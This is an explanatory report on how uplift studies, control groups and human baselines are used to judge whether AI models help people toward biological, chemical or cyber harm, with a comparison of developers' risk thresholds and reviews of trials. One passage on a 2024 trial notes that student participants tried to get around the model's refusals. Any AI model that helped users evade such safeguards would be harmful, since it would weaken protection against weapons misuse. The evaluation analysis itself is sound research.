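# Human baselines and control conditions in tests of AI uplift and AI capability

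## How uplift studies and human baselines work

An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people can do with an AI system to what similar people can do without one. A human baseline is a measured level of human performance used to interpret an AI system's score on a test. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups use both to judge whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some developers have tied their safety policies to the results through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

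The result depends heavily on which people are in the comparison, as an invented example shows. Researchers give 100 office workers two days and a search engine to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory experiment, and 4 of them produce a plan that a grader passes. Another 100 office workers also have an AI system, and 20 of them pass. Among biologists with doctorates, 60 in 100 pass with the search engine alone and 62 in 100 pass when they also have the AI system. The AI system alone passes in 40 of 100 attempts.

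With the same system, task and grader, someone could truthfully report that the system makes people five times as likely to succeed, that it makes almost no difference, that it beats ordinary people tenfold, or that it falls well short of experts. How alarming the results are depends on whether the person to worry about is more like the office worker or the biologist, and on what that person would have used otherwise.

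### Control groups and reference populations

The 20 passes among office workers with AI don't show how much the AI helped unless we know how many would have passed without it. An uplift study therefore needs a control group, participants in the same study who work without the AI system. Their control condition is the set of tools, information and rules they work under, here a search engine and two days. Many safety tests have no such group. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticize red-teaming for this. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. They write that the exercise usually ends when the output appears, and nobody measures what the same testers could have done with a web search.

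A human baseline instead shows how the AI system's own 40 per cent compares with people's scores. It needs a reference population, because "human performance" on this task is 4 per cent or 60 per cent depending on who took the test. These people need not belong to the same experiment, and may have taken the test years earlier. For this reason, Paskov, Wei and colleagues distinguish the two terms in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), for which they interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. The paper uses "control condition" for the comparison group used within a study to identify the effect of the AI, and "baseline" for an outside reference point that helps readers interpret the size of that effect.

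*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 0.277 on average and novices restricted to the internet scored 0.051. The difference between these scores is the uplift. Experts without AI scored 0.222, so the novices with AI also beat the expert baseline. But the experts were not a randomly assigned group, and they answered under different rules, with 15 to 30 minutes a question. The difference between 0.277 and 0.222 therefore combines the effect of the AI with every other difference between the two groups.

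Published human baselines often omit details needed to interpret them. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) for AI systems that process images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had.

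The word "uplift" suggests that the effect is always an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because AI access sometimes leaves performance unchanged or makes it worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" and notes that organisations disagree on what "uplift" means: the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for gains of one model version over another.

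### Random assignment

The effect of an AI system on a participant is the difference between how well she performs with it and how well she would have performed at the same moment without it. Researchers cannot observe this second quantity, called the counterfactual, because she cannot work both with and without the system at once. They estimate it from people who did not have the system, which works only if those people are like her in every other way that affects performance.

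Letting participants choose whether to use the AI would make the groups less alike. People who take up AI tools early tend to be more skilled and more motivated, as *Principles and Guidelines* points out, and they might have done better even without the tool. Random assignment, in effect a coin toss for each participant, removes this problem. On average, it spreads talent, patience and prior knowledge evenly across the groups, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups then comes from either the AI or chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the groups grow.

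*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

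Researchers can also estimate the counterfactual by testing the same person with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternate between AI access and internet-only access from task to task. Alternation cancels out differences in ability between people, though what a participant learns on one task may carry over to the next. The sample is still small, and the virology scores above come from these ten people. For the coding tasks, the researchers used 47 other participants with science and programming backgrounds and assigned each to only one condition.

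Random assignment only ensures that the groups are comparable at the start of a study. Control participants can still open a chatbot on their phones, which researchers call contamination. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so the treatment group may work harder because it expects to do well, and the control group may become discouraged. Bean and colleagues, for example, could hide which model participants were using, but not the fact that they were using one.

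### Difference and ratio

Two simple measures summarise the result when each participant either succeeds or fails. If *p*₁ is the success rate of the treatment group (the people with AI) and *p*₀ that of the control group, then

- the difference in success rates is *p*₁ − *p*₀;
- the risk ratio is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀.

For the office workers, the difference is 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points and the risk ratio is 20 ÷ 4 = 5. For the biologists, the difference is 2 points and the ratio is 62 ÷ 60, or about 1.03. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is often a death or a heart attack.

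Neither number is enough alone. A rise from 0.2 to 1 per cent also has a risk ratio of 5, yet it adds fewer than one success per hundred people. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, part of a handbook for reviewers of medical trials, that the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. If 60 per cent of biologists succeed unaided, the ratio would be only 1.67 even if all of them succeeded with an AI system. A fivefold increase is therefore impossible when more than 20 per cent of the control group succeeds, so a rule that requires one would miss any uplift in such a group.

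When nobody in the control group succeeds, calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 85.3 per cent of the 34 students with AI diagnosed one of the cases correctly, and none of the 34 without it did. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats such a ratio as infinite and as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they lacked. The warning is sensible, but a zero in a small group is weak evidence that the true success rate is zero. If 8 per cent of such students could solve the case unaided, a group of 34 would still contain no successes about 6 per cent of the time, and the real ratio would be near 11. Higgins and colleagues describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to each group's counts of successes and failures, which gives a ratio of 59 here. The difference between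 the two observed success rates, 85 percentage points, can be calculated without a correction.

A third measure, the odds ratio, often appears in headlines in place of the risk ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the office workers' odds are 20 to 80 with AI and 4 to 96 without. This gives an odds ratio of 6, compared with a risk ratio of 5. The difference between the two ratios grows as success becomes more common. Across all cases, the students in the rheumatology trial were right 77.5 per cent of the time with AI and 32.4 per cent without, a risk ratio of 2.4, but the published odds ratio is 7.0. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is also an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies, about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, give a risk ratio of roughly 3.4.

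### People alone, AI alone, people with AI

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The difference between people with AI and people alone is the uplift. Comparing the AI alone to people alone shows how it performs against a human baseline. Comparing people with AI to the AI alone shows whether human involvement improves the AI's results or makes them worse.

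The largest body of evidence on designs of this type is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The table shows two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, alongside the invented task and one of the biology tests that Zhang and colleagues used.

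| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | People with AI (%) | Uplift (points) | Against the better of the two alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment plan, office workers (invented) | 4 | 40 | 20 | +16 | −20 |
| Experiment plan, biologists (invented) | 60 | 40 | 62 | +2 | +2 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
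| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices | 10.4 | 41.1 (average of several models) | 41.3 | +30.9 | +0.2 |

The hotel and bird experiments used equally accurate AI and the same pool of participants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. Their average may understate what people can achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the same studies and finds that most gave participants few chances to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right.

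An AI system's own score is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement of uplift. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the three models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly worse than the control group. Part of the gap arose because people left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also often suggested a correct condition that the participant then failed to list. These were 2024 models, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would narrow the gap.

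An AI's own score can also understate how well a person performs with its help. In the bird experiment, the pair scored 17 points higher than the AI alone. For physical work, which a language model can't do itself, a score on written questions is an even less direct measure of how much the model helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, warns that strong results on such tests may overstate the help novices get with lab work.

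### What the task leaves open

After choosing the task, researchers still have to decide who takes part, how to recruit them, how much training and pay to give them, how long they may work, and what tools the control group may use. They also need a decision rule that states how large a difference counts as uplift and how certain they must be of it.

Bean and colleagues recruited members of the public through an online platform, paid them £2.25 each and let the control group use any familiar source. Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour, and had the control group avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results. Bean and colleagues found no benefit from AI, while Zhang and colleagues found a large one. The trials also used different tasks and models, so it is impossible to tell from these two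 results how much of the difference comes from the choice of people and conditions.

Methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity that such choices can weaken. Construct validity is the degree to which the tasks, tools and scores represent what the researchers mean to study. It suffers if, for example, the control group's tools differ from those a real person without the AI would use. Internal validity is the degree to which AI access alone caused the measured difference. It fails if control participants secretly use chatbots or if one group gets better training or pay. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people and settings. It depends heavily on whom the researchers recruited, how practised those people were with AI and how much time they had.

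*Principles and Guidelines* proposes that any claim of this sort should fit into one sentence that names the population, the task, the form of AI access, the effect with its margin of error, the comparison and the period. For the invented trial, the sentence would be: "Among office workers planning a laboratory experiment over two days, access to this AI system and a search engine raised the pass rate by 16 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 25), compared with access to the search engine alone." The claim "AI makes people five times better at planning experiments" omits most of these details, and the biologists' results in the same trial contradict it.

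## What developers' risk thresholds say about the comparison

For biological and chemical weapons, most large AI developers define their capability thresholds by the help a model could give a person. These thresholds therefore concern uplift, and anyone testing one has to know whom the model is helping, to do what, by how much, and compared with which tools. The developers specify some of these details and leave the rest to the tester.

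The result can affect which safeguards a model needs and whether its development continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires robust safeguards against misuse before the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy as of February 2026, these protections include automated filters, access controls and security controls.

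### Five frameworks side by side

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, compared the developers' frameworks clause by clause before designing their own trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The table takes its wording for Amazon (2025 edition), Google DeepMind (2024) and Meta (2026) from their comparison. For Anthropic, it gives the threshold for known weapons as described by Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. For OpenAI, it gives the High threshold.

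| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability | "novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | a "non-subject matter expert" | Google DeepMind: "medium resourced" actors |
| To do what | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Google DeepMind: "development, preparation, execution" |
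| Relative to which tools | "tools available in 2021" | none named in the threshold sentence | other publicly available research or tools | Google DeepMind: a "baseline"; Meta: "textbooks, internet, existing AI" |
| By how much | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly help" | "material uplift" | Meta: "level of uplift" |
| Who judges | company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | the company, with outside review of its risk reports | the company | the companies |

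None of the thresholds quantifies the amount of help. They also cover different tasks. A trial that ends once participants have a workable plan for making something covers all of OpenAI's task but only part of Anthropic's or Amazon's, which also include deployment.

### OpenAI's reference date

OpenAI still measures assistance against tools available in 2021. It repeated that wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. At the time, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In September, however, it was still applying the 2025 wording of the Critical cybersecurity threshold to its coming model, Astra.

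The year matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The imagined person without AI has search engines, scientific papers and online forums, but no modern chatbot. Because the date is fixed, small improvements from one model to the next can add up to a large uplift.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example date when deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without advanced AI. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI instead compares its researchers' output with a 2024 baseline.

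The governance framework is less consistent. It places a model in the lowest tier if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date given. For the next tier up, OpenAI uses the 2021 tools as the baseline, but its example is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find "via open internet or manuals", again with no date. Because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, a model could fit both tiers by offering little advantage over a 2026 search engine but a large one over the 2021 tools.

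OpenAI's full phrase is "unlimited access" to the 2021 tools, where "unlimited" could refer to the range of tools or to the time a person may spend with them. If it refers to time, the comparison is with somebody who can read for months. A one-day trial would then overstate the uplift if the control group would have caught up with more time.

At a later stage, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The 2021 date therefore determines whether a model counts as dangerous, but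 the safeguards it then needs can depend on which other models are available.

In practice the comparison with 2021 may never take place, because OpenAI's procedure does not require anyone to test a group of novices working with 2021 tools. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. The advisory group reviews the scores and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies, or conclude from the scores alone that the model is below the threshold. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and company leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the document does not discuss the capability tests in detail. Readers therefore can't work out how OpenAI infers from a model's own score what novices could do with it.

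### Anthropic's changing actor

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. In June 2025, Ho and Berg described the actor in the known-weapons threshold as a person or group with a basic technical background, and Gupta and colleagues quote the word "undergraduate" from Anthropic's description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a changed threshold for novel weapons and a new threshold for automated AI research among the revisions to the policy, but no change to the threshold for known weapons.

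Until version 3.3 of the RSP took effect on 26 May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

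With this change, Anthropic moved from an uplift threshold to something closer to a human baseline. Researchers could test the old wording by giving the model to some expert teams, withholding it from others and comparing the results. The new wording requires them to compare the model with the best specialists in the world, who are few and hard to recruit. The two tests could easily give different results, because a model might save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best member, or match a leading specialist but add little to a team that already has one.

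Anthropic said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company considers the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. Anthropic's underlying concern may have been the same all along, but the change is substantive for testers because it requires different participants and a different experiment.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers both possibilities. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. The threshold does not include the 2021 date, so it does not specify what the expert could have done without the model.

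### What the remaining words leave open

A "basic relevant technical background" could mean one school course or a university degree. OpenAI's "novice" has at least some relevant training, so is closer to what this report calls a trained non-expert. The ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds in the trial by Zhang and colleagues might not qualify. Gupta and colleagues had to decide how much background to allow before they could recruit people who fit Amazon's term, "non-subject matter expert". For biology, they accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a major or minor in the field. They excluded people with no training because they could not act on a model's instructions, and experts because they could already do much of the work unaided.

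Google DeepMind's phrase "medium resourced" refers to means, not education. A doctoral student in microbiology may have almost no money, and a rich amateur with no training may be able to hire someone who has it. A trial that screens participants by coursework reveals little about either of them.

The word "public" is just as open to interpretation. Gupta and colleagues take publicly available tools to mean internet search, open literature and community forums, and their control group used a traditional search engine. Many chatbots are also free to anyone, which makes them publicly available tools in ordinary English. Meta includes existing AI in its baseline, so the baseline gets harder to beat each time a better model comes out.

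"Significantly help" is the loosest of these phrases, since a tester could measure the help against a textbook, a search engine or last year's model without contradicting it. Help could also mean that more people succeed, that the same people produce better plans, or that they finish sooner. The thresholds don't specify what share of people must succeed either. If a model enabled one novice in a thousand to make a known agent, OpenAI could reasonably call that meaningful, because so many people use its products, or dismiss it, because nearly every novice still failed. Of the developers that Gupta and colleagues compare, only Amazon addresses this for CBRN weapons, with the word "reliably". The team still had to devise its own numerical rules for "reliably" and "material" before it could report a result.

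### One result under several wordings

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 400 people who have each taken one college biology course. The researchers randomly assign 100 people to each of four sets of tools and give everyone a harmless planning task that resembles part of the dangerous one.

| Tools allowed | Pass rate (%) | Advantage of the new model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5 | 22 |
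| Today's search engines and websites, no AI assistants | 8 | 19 |
| Today's search engines and websites, with last year's AI model | 24 | 3 |
| Today's search engines and websites, with the new AI model | 27 | |

The new model raises the pass rate by 22 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 32. OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss that increase as meaningless, so the result meets the comparison in its High threshold. Compared with Meta's baseline, which includes existing AI, the increase is 3 points, with an interval from −9 to 15, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

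For Amazon, the answer depends on whether last year's model counts as a publicly available tool. If it doesn't, the advantage is 19 points, but 73 of the 100 people with the new model still failed, which is hard to describe as reliable. The 22-point advantage fits Anthropic's "significantly help" and the 3-point advantage does not, but the threshold doesn't specify which comparison to use. The trial has no bearing on Anthropic's newer threshold for novel weapons because no specialist took part.

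All four companies could report these results truthfully. But a newspaper reader who learned that one model had crossed its developer's threshold and another had not might reasonably conclude that the first was more dangerous, even though the two models could be equally capable.

### Reasons for general wording

One main reason developers give for keeping their wording general is that threats and tests change. OpenAI expects its approach to evolve, and it warns that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities can show that an earlier test underestimated them. Gupta and colleagues expect that testers will have to recalibrate their scoring rules and cut-offs as models improve. A fixed number could also mislead if the test behind it turned out to be poor, which is a fair argument for leaving some room for judgement.

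The argument for leaving out the comparator is weaker when a company can revise its policy often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and published a marked-up copy showing the changes with each of the last four. It could revise a date or a percentage in the same way, and readers would see the change. When the wording is general, testers can switch from a search engine to last year's model as the baseline without anyone editing the policy.

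The other reason is that details can be hazardous. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its results to protect safety and intellectual property. Some secrecy is justified, since a full scoring guide for a weapons task could help someone carry it out. Ho and Berg accept that this probably explains some of the gaps, but doubt that it explains them all. Their example is Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, a model released in 2025. The company defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement on an internet-only score of 25 per cent. If scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, the largest possible improvement is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, although doing so would not have helped a terrorist.

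The same applies to most of what the thresholds omit. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse the participants' level of education, the year of the comparison tools or the size of the gain that counts. Gupta and colleagues published the level of education and the size of the gain, but not a year for the tools.

Developers can also reply that precise wording matters less because they err on the side of caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4, and Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, although they found the evidence of real danger inconclusive. This caution is a real protection and probably matters more than any single phrase in the frameworks. But a developer still needs a comparison to rule something out. In the invented trial, a company could conclude in good faith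 that the new model added little if it compared the model with last year's, but not if it used the tools of 2021 as the comparison.

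## Novices, trained non-experts and experts as participants

A novice has little or no training in the field tested. A trained non-expert, such as a science student, has some relevant education but no specialist experience, and an expert has advanced training or professional experience. Most developers define their thresholds for known weapons in terms of people towards the lower end of this range, but Anthropic's recent biology trials recruited people with doctorates. The choice of participants matters because the same AI system may help one group far more than another, and a test that suits one group may be too hard or too easy to show any change in another.

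### How prior skill changes uplift

A novice who would fail a task unaided can improve her score by nearly the full range. Much of the knowledge she lacks is already written down, and a chatbot can find it, explain the vocabulary and put the steps in order. But she still has to ask useful questions and notice wrong answers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a "capture the flag" contest in which 41 people attacked deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. The more expert users included more technical detail in their prompts, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks.

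An expert can use incomplete or partly wrong help because she can fill the gaps and discard the mistakes, but she would often have done well without the help.

Suppose an AI system writes a ten-step plan that works only if every step is right, and its mistakes are independent. A novice would have no chance without the plan and follows it as written. An expert would succeed 20 per cent of the time without the plan, and when she uses it she corrects four out of five of its mistakes. If the AI gets each step right with probability *q*, the novice succeeds with probability *q*¹⁰ and the expert with probability (1 − (1 − *q*)/5)¹⁰.

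| Chance that each AI step is right (%) | Novice with AI (%) | Expert with AI (%) | Novice uplift (points) | Expert uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 54 | +3 | +34 |
| 90 | 35 | 82 | +35 | +62 |
| 99 | 90 | 98 | +90 | +78 |

The weakest model gives substantial help only to the expert, while the strongest helps the novice more than the expert, because its output needs little correction and the novice had a baseline of zero. A finding that novices or experts gain most may therefore hold for one generation of models but not the next.

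Asking users is a poor way to find out how much an AI helped them. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists probe Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from 2026, and several independently concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least about. One specialist cautioned that people may get this impression partly because they struggle to recognise errors outside their own field.

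### Floor and ceiling effects

A test can hide real help from AI if it is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI (a floor effect), or so easy that nearly everyone passes either way (a ceiling effect).

In another invented example, each person has an ability score. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the averages are 30 for novices, 50 for trained non-experts and 70 for experts. AI access adds 10 points to everyone's score. The table shows the percentage of each group that passes each of three tests, without AI and with it.

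| Test | Novices | Trained non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (pass mark 30) | 50 → 84 | 98 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Medium (pass mark 50) | 2 → 16 | 50 → 84 | 98 → 99.9 |
| Hard (pass mark 70) | 0 → 0.1 | 2 → 16 | 50 → 84 |

Everyone receives the same help, but only novices appear to benefit on the easy test, while on the hard test experts appear to benefit most and novices not at all. On the medium test, whether novices or trained non-experts benefit more also depends on the measure. Trained non-experts have the larger gain in percentage points (34 against 14), while novices have the larger risk ratio (about 7 against 1.7).

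In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 per cent of novices with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the whole workflow. The workflow may have been too hard for novices. When so few people finish, the completion rate gives little evidence of whether the AI helped the others get further.

Researchers can avoid the problem by piloting the task and adjusting its difficulty until the control group scores near the middle of the range. They can also give partial credit or set several tasks of increasing difficulty. Partial credit has a drawback in this field, because a plan that is 70 per cent right may be as useless to an attacker as one that is 30 per cent right. A trial therefore needs both the partial score, to detect whether the AI helps, and the rate of complete success, to judge whether the help matters.

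### The 2024 trials by OpenAI and RAND

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use its GPT-4 model and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. A specialist scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

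GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, but doesn't specify for which group. The trial is therefore better described as inconclusive than as showing no effect.

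The experts and students used different models, which may partly explain why the experts' measured gain was more than three times as large. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. By OpenAI's count, about 10 per cent of student conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of expert conversations, and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. The students also had more experience with chatbots. About half of them used chatbots daily, compared with very few of the experts.

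The scoring method may also have lowered the students' scores. A participant who missed an early step got no points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, so an AI system that helped only with those advanced steps would not have raised that person's score.

The sample was also too small to compare skill levels. If *N* people take part, half of them with AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the measured uplift has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2σ/√*N*. If the same people are split into two equal skill groups, each group's uplift has a standard error of 2σ/√(*N*/2), and the difference between the two uplifts has a standard error of 4σ/√*N*, twice that of the overall uplift. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference in uplift between skill groups takes four times as many people as detecting an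 overall uplift of the same size. Assuming σ was 2 points in OpenAI's trial, the 0.63-point difference between experts and students has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.9 to 2.2.

RAND tested teams instead of individuals. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers. Each team played attackers in one of four scenarios and wrote a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

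Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and internet-only teams averaged 3.52. If the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.64). All of these plans scored in the lower part of the scale, where the specialists saw flaws that would need more work or rule the plan out.

Mouton and colleagues recommended that each of the 12 teams include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. They then added three teams with different backgrounds to the third scenario.

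| Team in the third scenario | Tools | Score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed expertise | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Mixed expertise | Internet and chatbot A | 2.37 |
| Mixed expertise | Internet and chatbot B | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, little biology or AI | Internet and chatbot A | 2.12 |
| Operational experience, little biology or AI | Internet and chatbot B | 1.25 |
| AI experience, no biology or operations | Internet and chatbot B | 5.24 |

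The three extra teams had no internet-only counterparts. The two low-skill teams scored 1.45 and 2.32 points below the mixed internet-only team, but those gaps combine the effect of the chatbot with the effect of knowing less biology. Chatbot B helped a little if a similar team would have scored 1.0 with the internet alone, but hurt performance if that team would have scored 2.0. So although the study included people of different skill levels, it can't show how uplift varies with skill.

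The highest-scoring of the 15 plans came from the team with AI experience and no background in biology. Its lead is partly an artefact of the grading, because fewer specialists graded it and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. But Mouton and colleagues traced the plan's strength in biology to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers during the exercise, not to the chatbot. Participants who start as novices may therefore no longer be novices after 80 hours.

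Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Only four teams worked with the internet alone, so a single unusual team can shift the result. One of the four used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario.

Researchers can reduce this problem by matching participants before randomising them. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial of AI assistance in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), paired 40 participants mainly by their experience of such work, then randomly gave one member of each pair the AI system. Matching makes it much less likely that a group of 20 will contain most of the strong participants by chance.

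### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic has tested several models on one demanding virology task, using people with doctorate-level training. The participants write a complete laboratory protocol but do no laboratory work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.5, describes the trial for that model, and the consultancy Deloitte designed both the trial and its scoring guide. Graders mark each protocol for overall quality and count how many of 18 possible "critical failures" it contains, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable.

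| AI system | People with AI | Internet-only control | Time | Average score with AI (0 to 1) | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 16 hours over 4 days | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 (the same people) | 16 hours over 3 days | 0.64, read from a chart | 4.3 |

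Anthropic reported that the group using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, so the control score was about 0.34. Before the trial, the company had registered that more than doubling the control score would be an important sign of growing capability. The AI group fell short of that threshold, about 0.68, by roughly one hundredth of the scale. With 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, replacing one participant could easily have changed the outcome.

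Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61, down from the earlier figure of 0.668. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio of the group's score to the control score falls from 1.97 to about 1.8.

Anthropic published the scores from the Mythos Preview trial only in a chart, and secondary accounts give different values for the control group, which had only internet access. In one account, participants with the model scored 0.64 and the control group scored 0.37, a ratio of 1.7. In another, the control group scored 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.4. According to Anthropic, participants with the model produced significantly better protocols than the control group, but the control group had six people, so any ratio based on its average is imprecise.

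Participants who used Opus 4.6 in this trial wrote worse protocols than those who used Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is the later model and did at least about as well on most of Anthropic's other biology tests. The Opus 4.6 group had one day less and was made up of different people. Differences between small groups of experts can thus be as large as the differences between models that the trial is meant to measure.

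Participants with doctorates did not score near the top of the scale. Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two critical failures. If the study had counted only flawless protocols as successes, the treatment and control groups would both have scored zero and it would have measured no uplift, even though average quality clearly improved.

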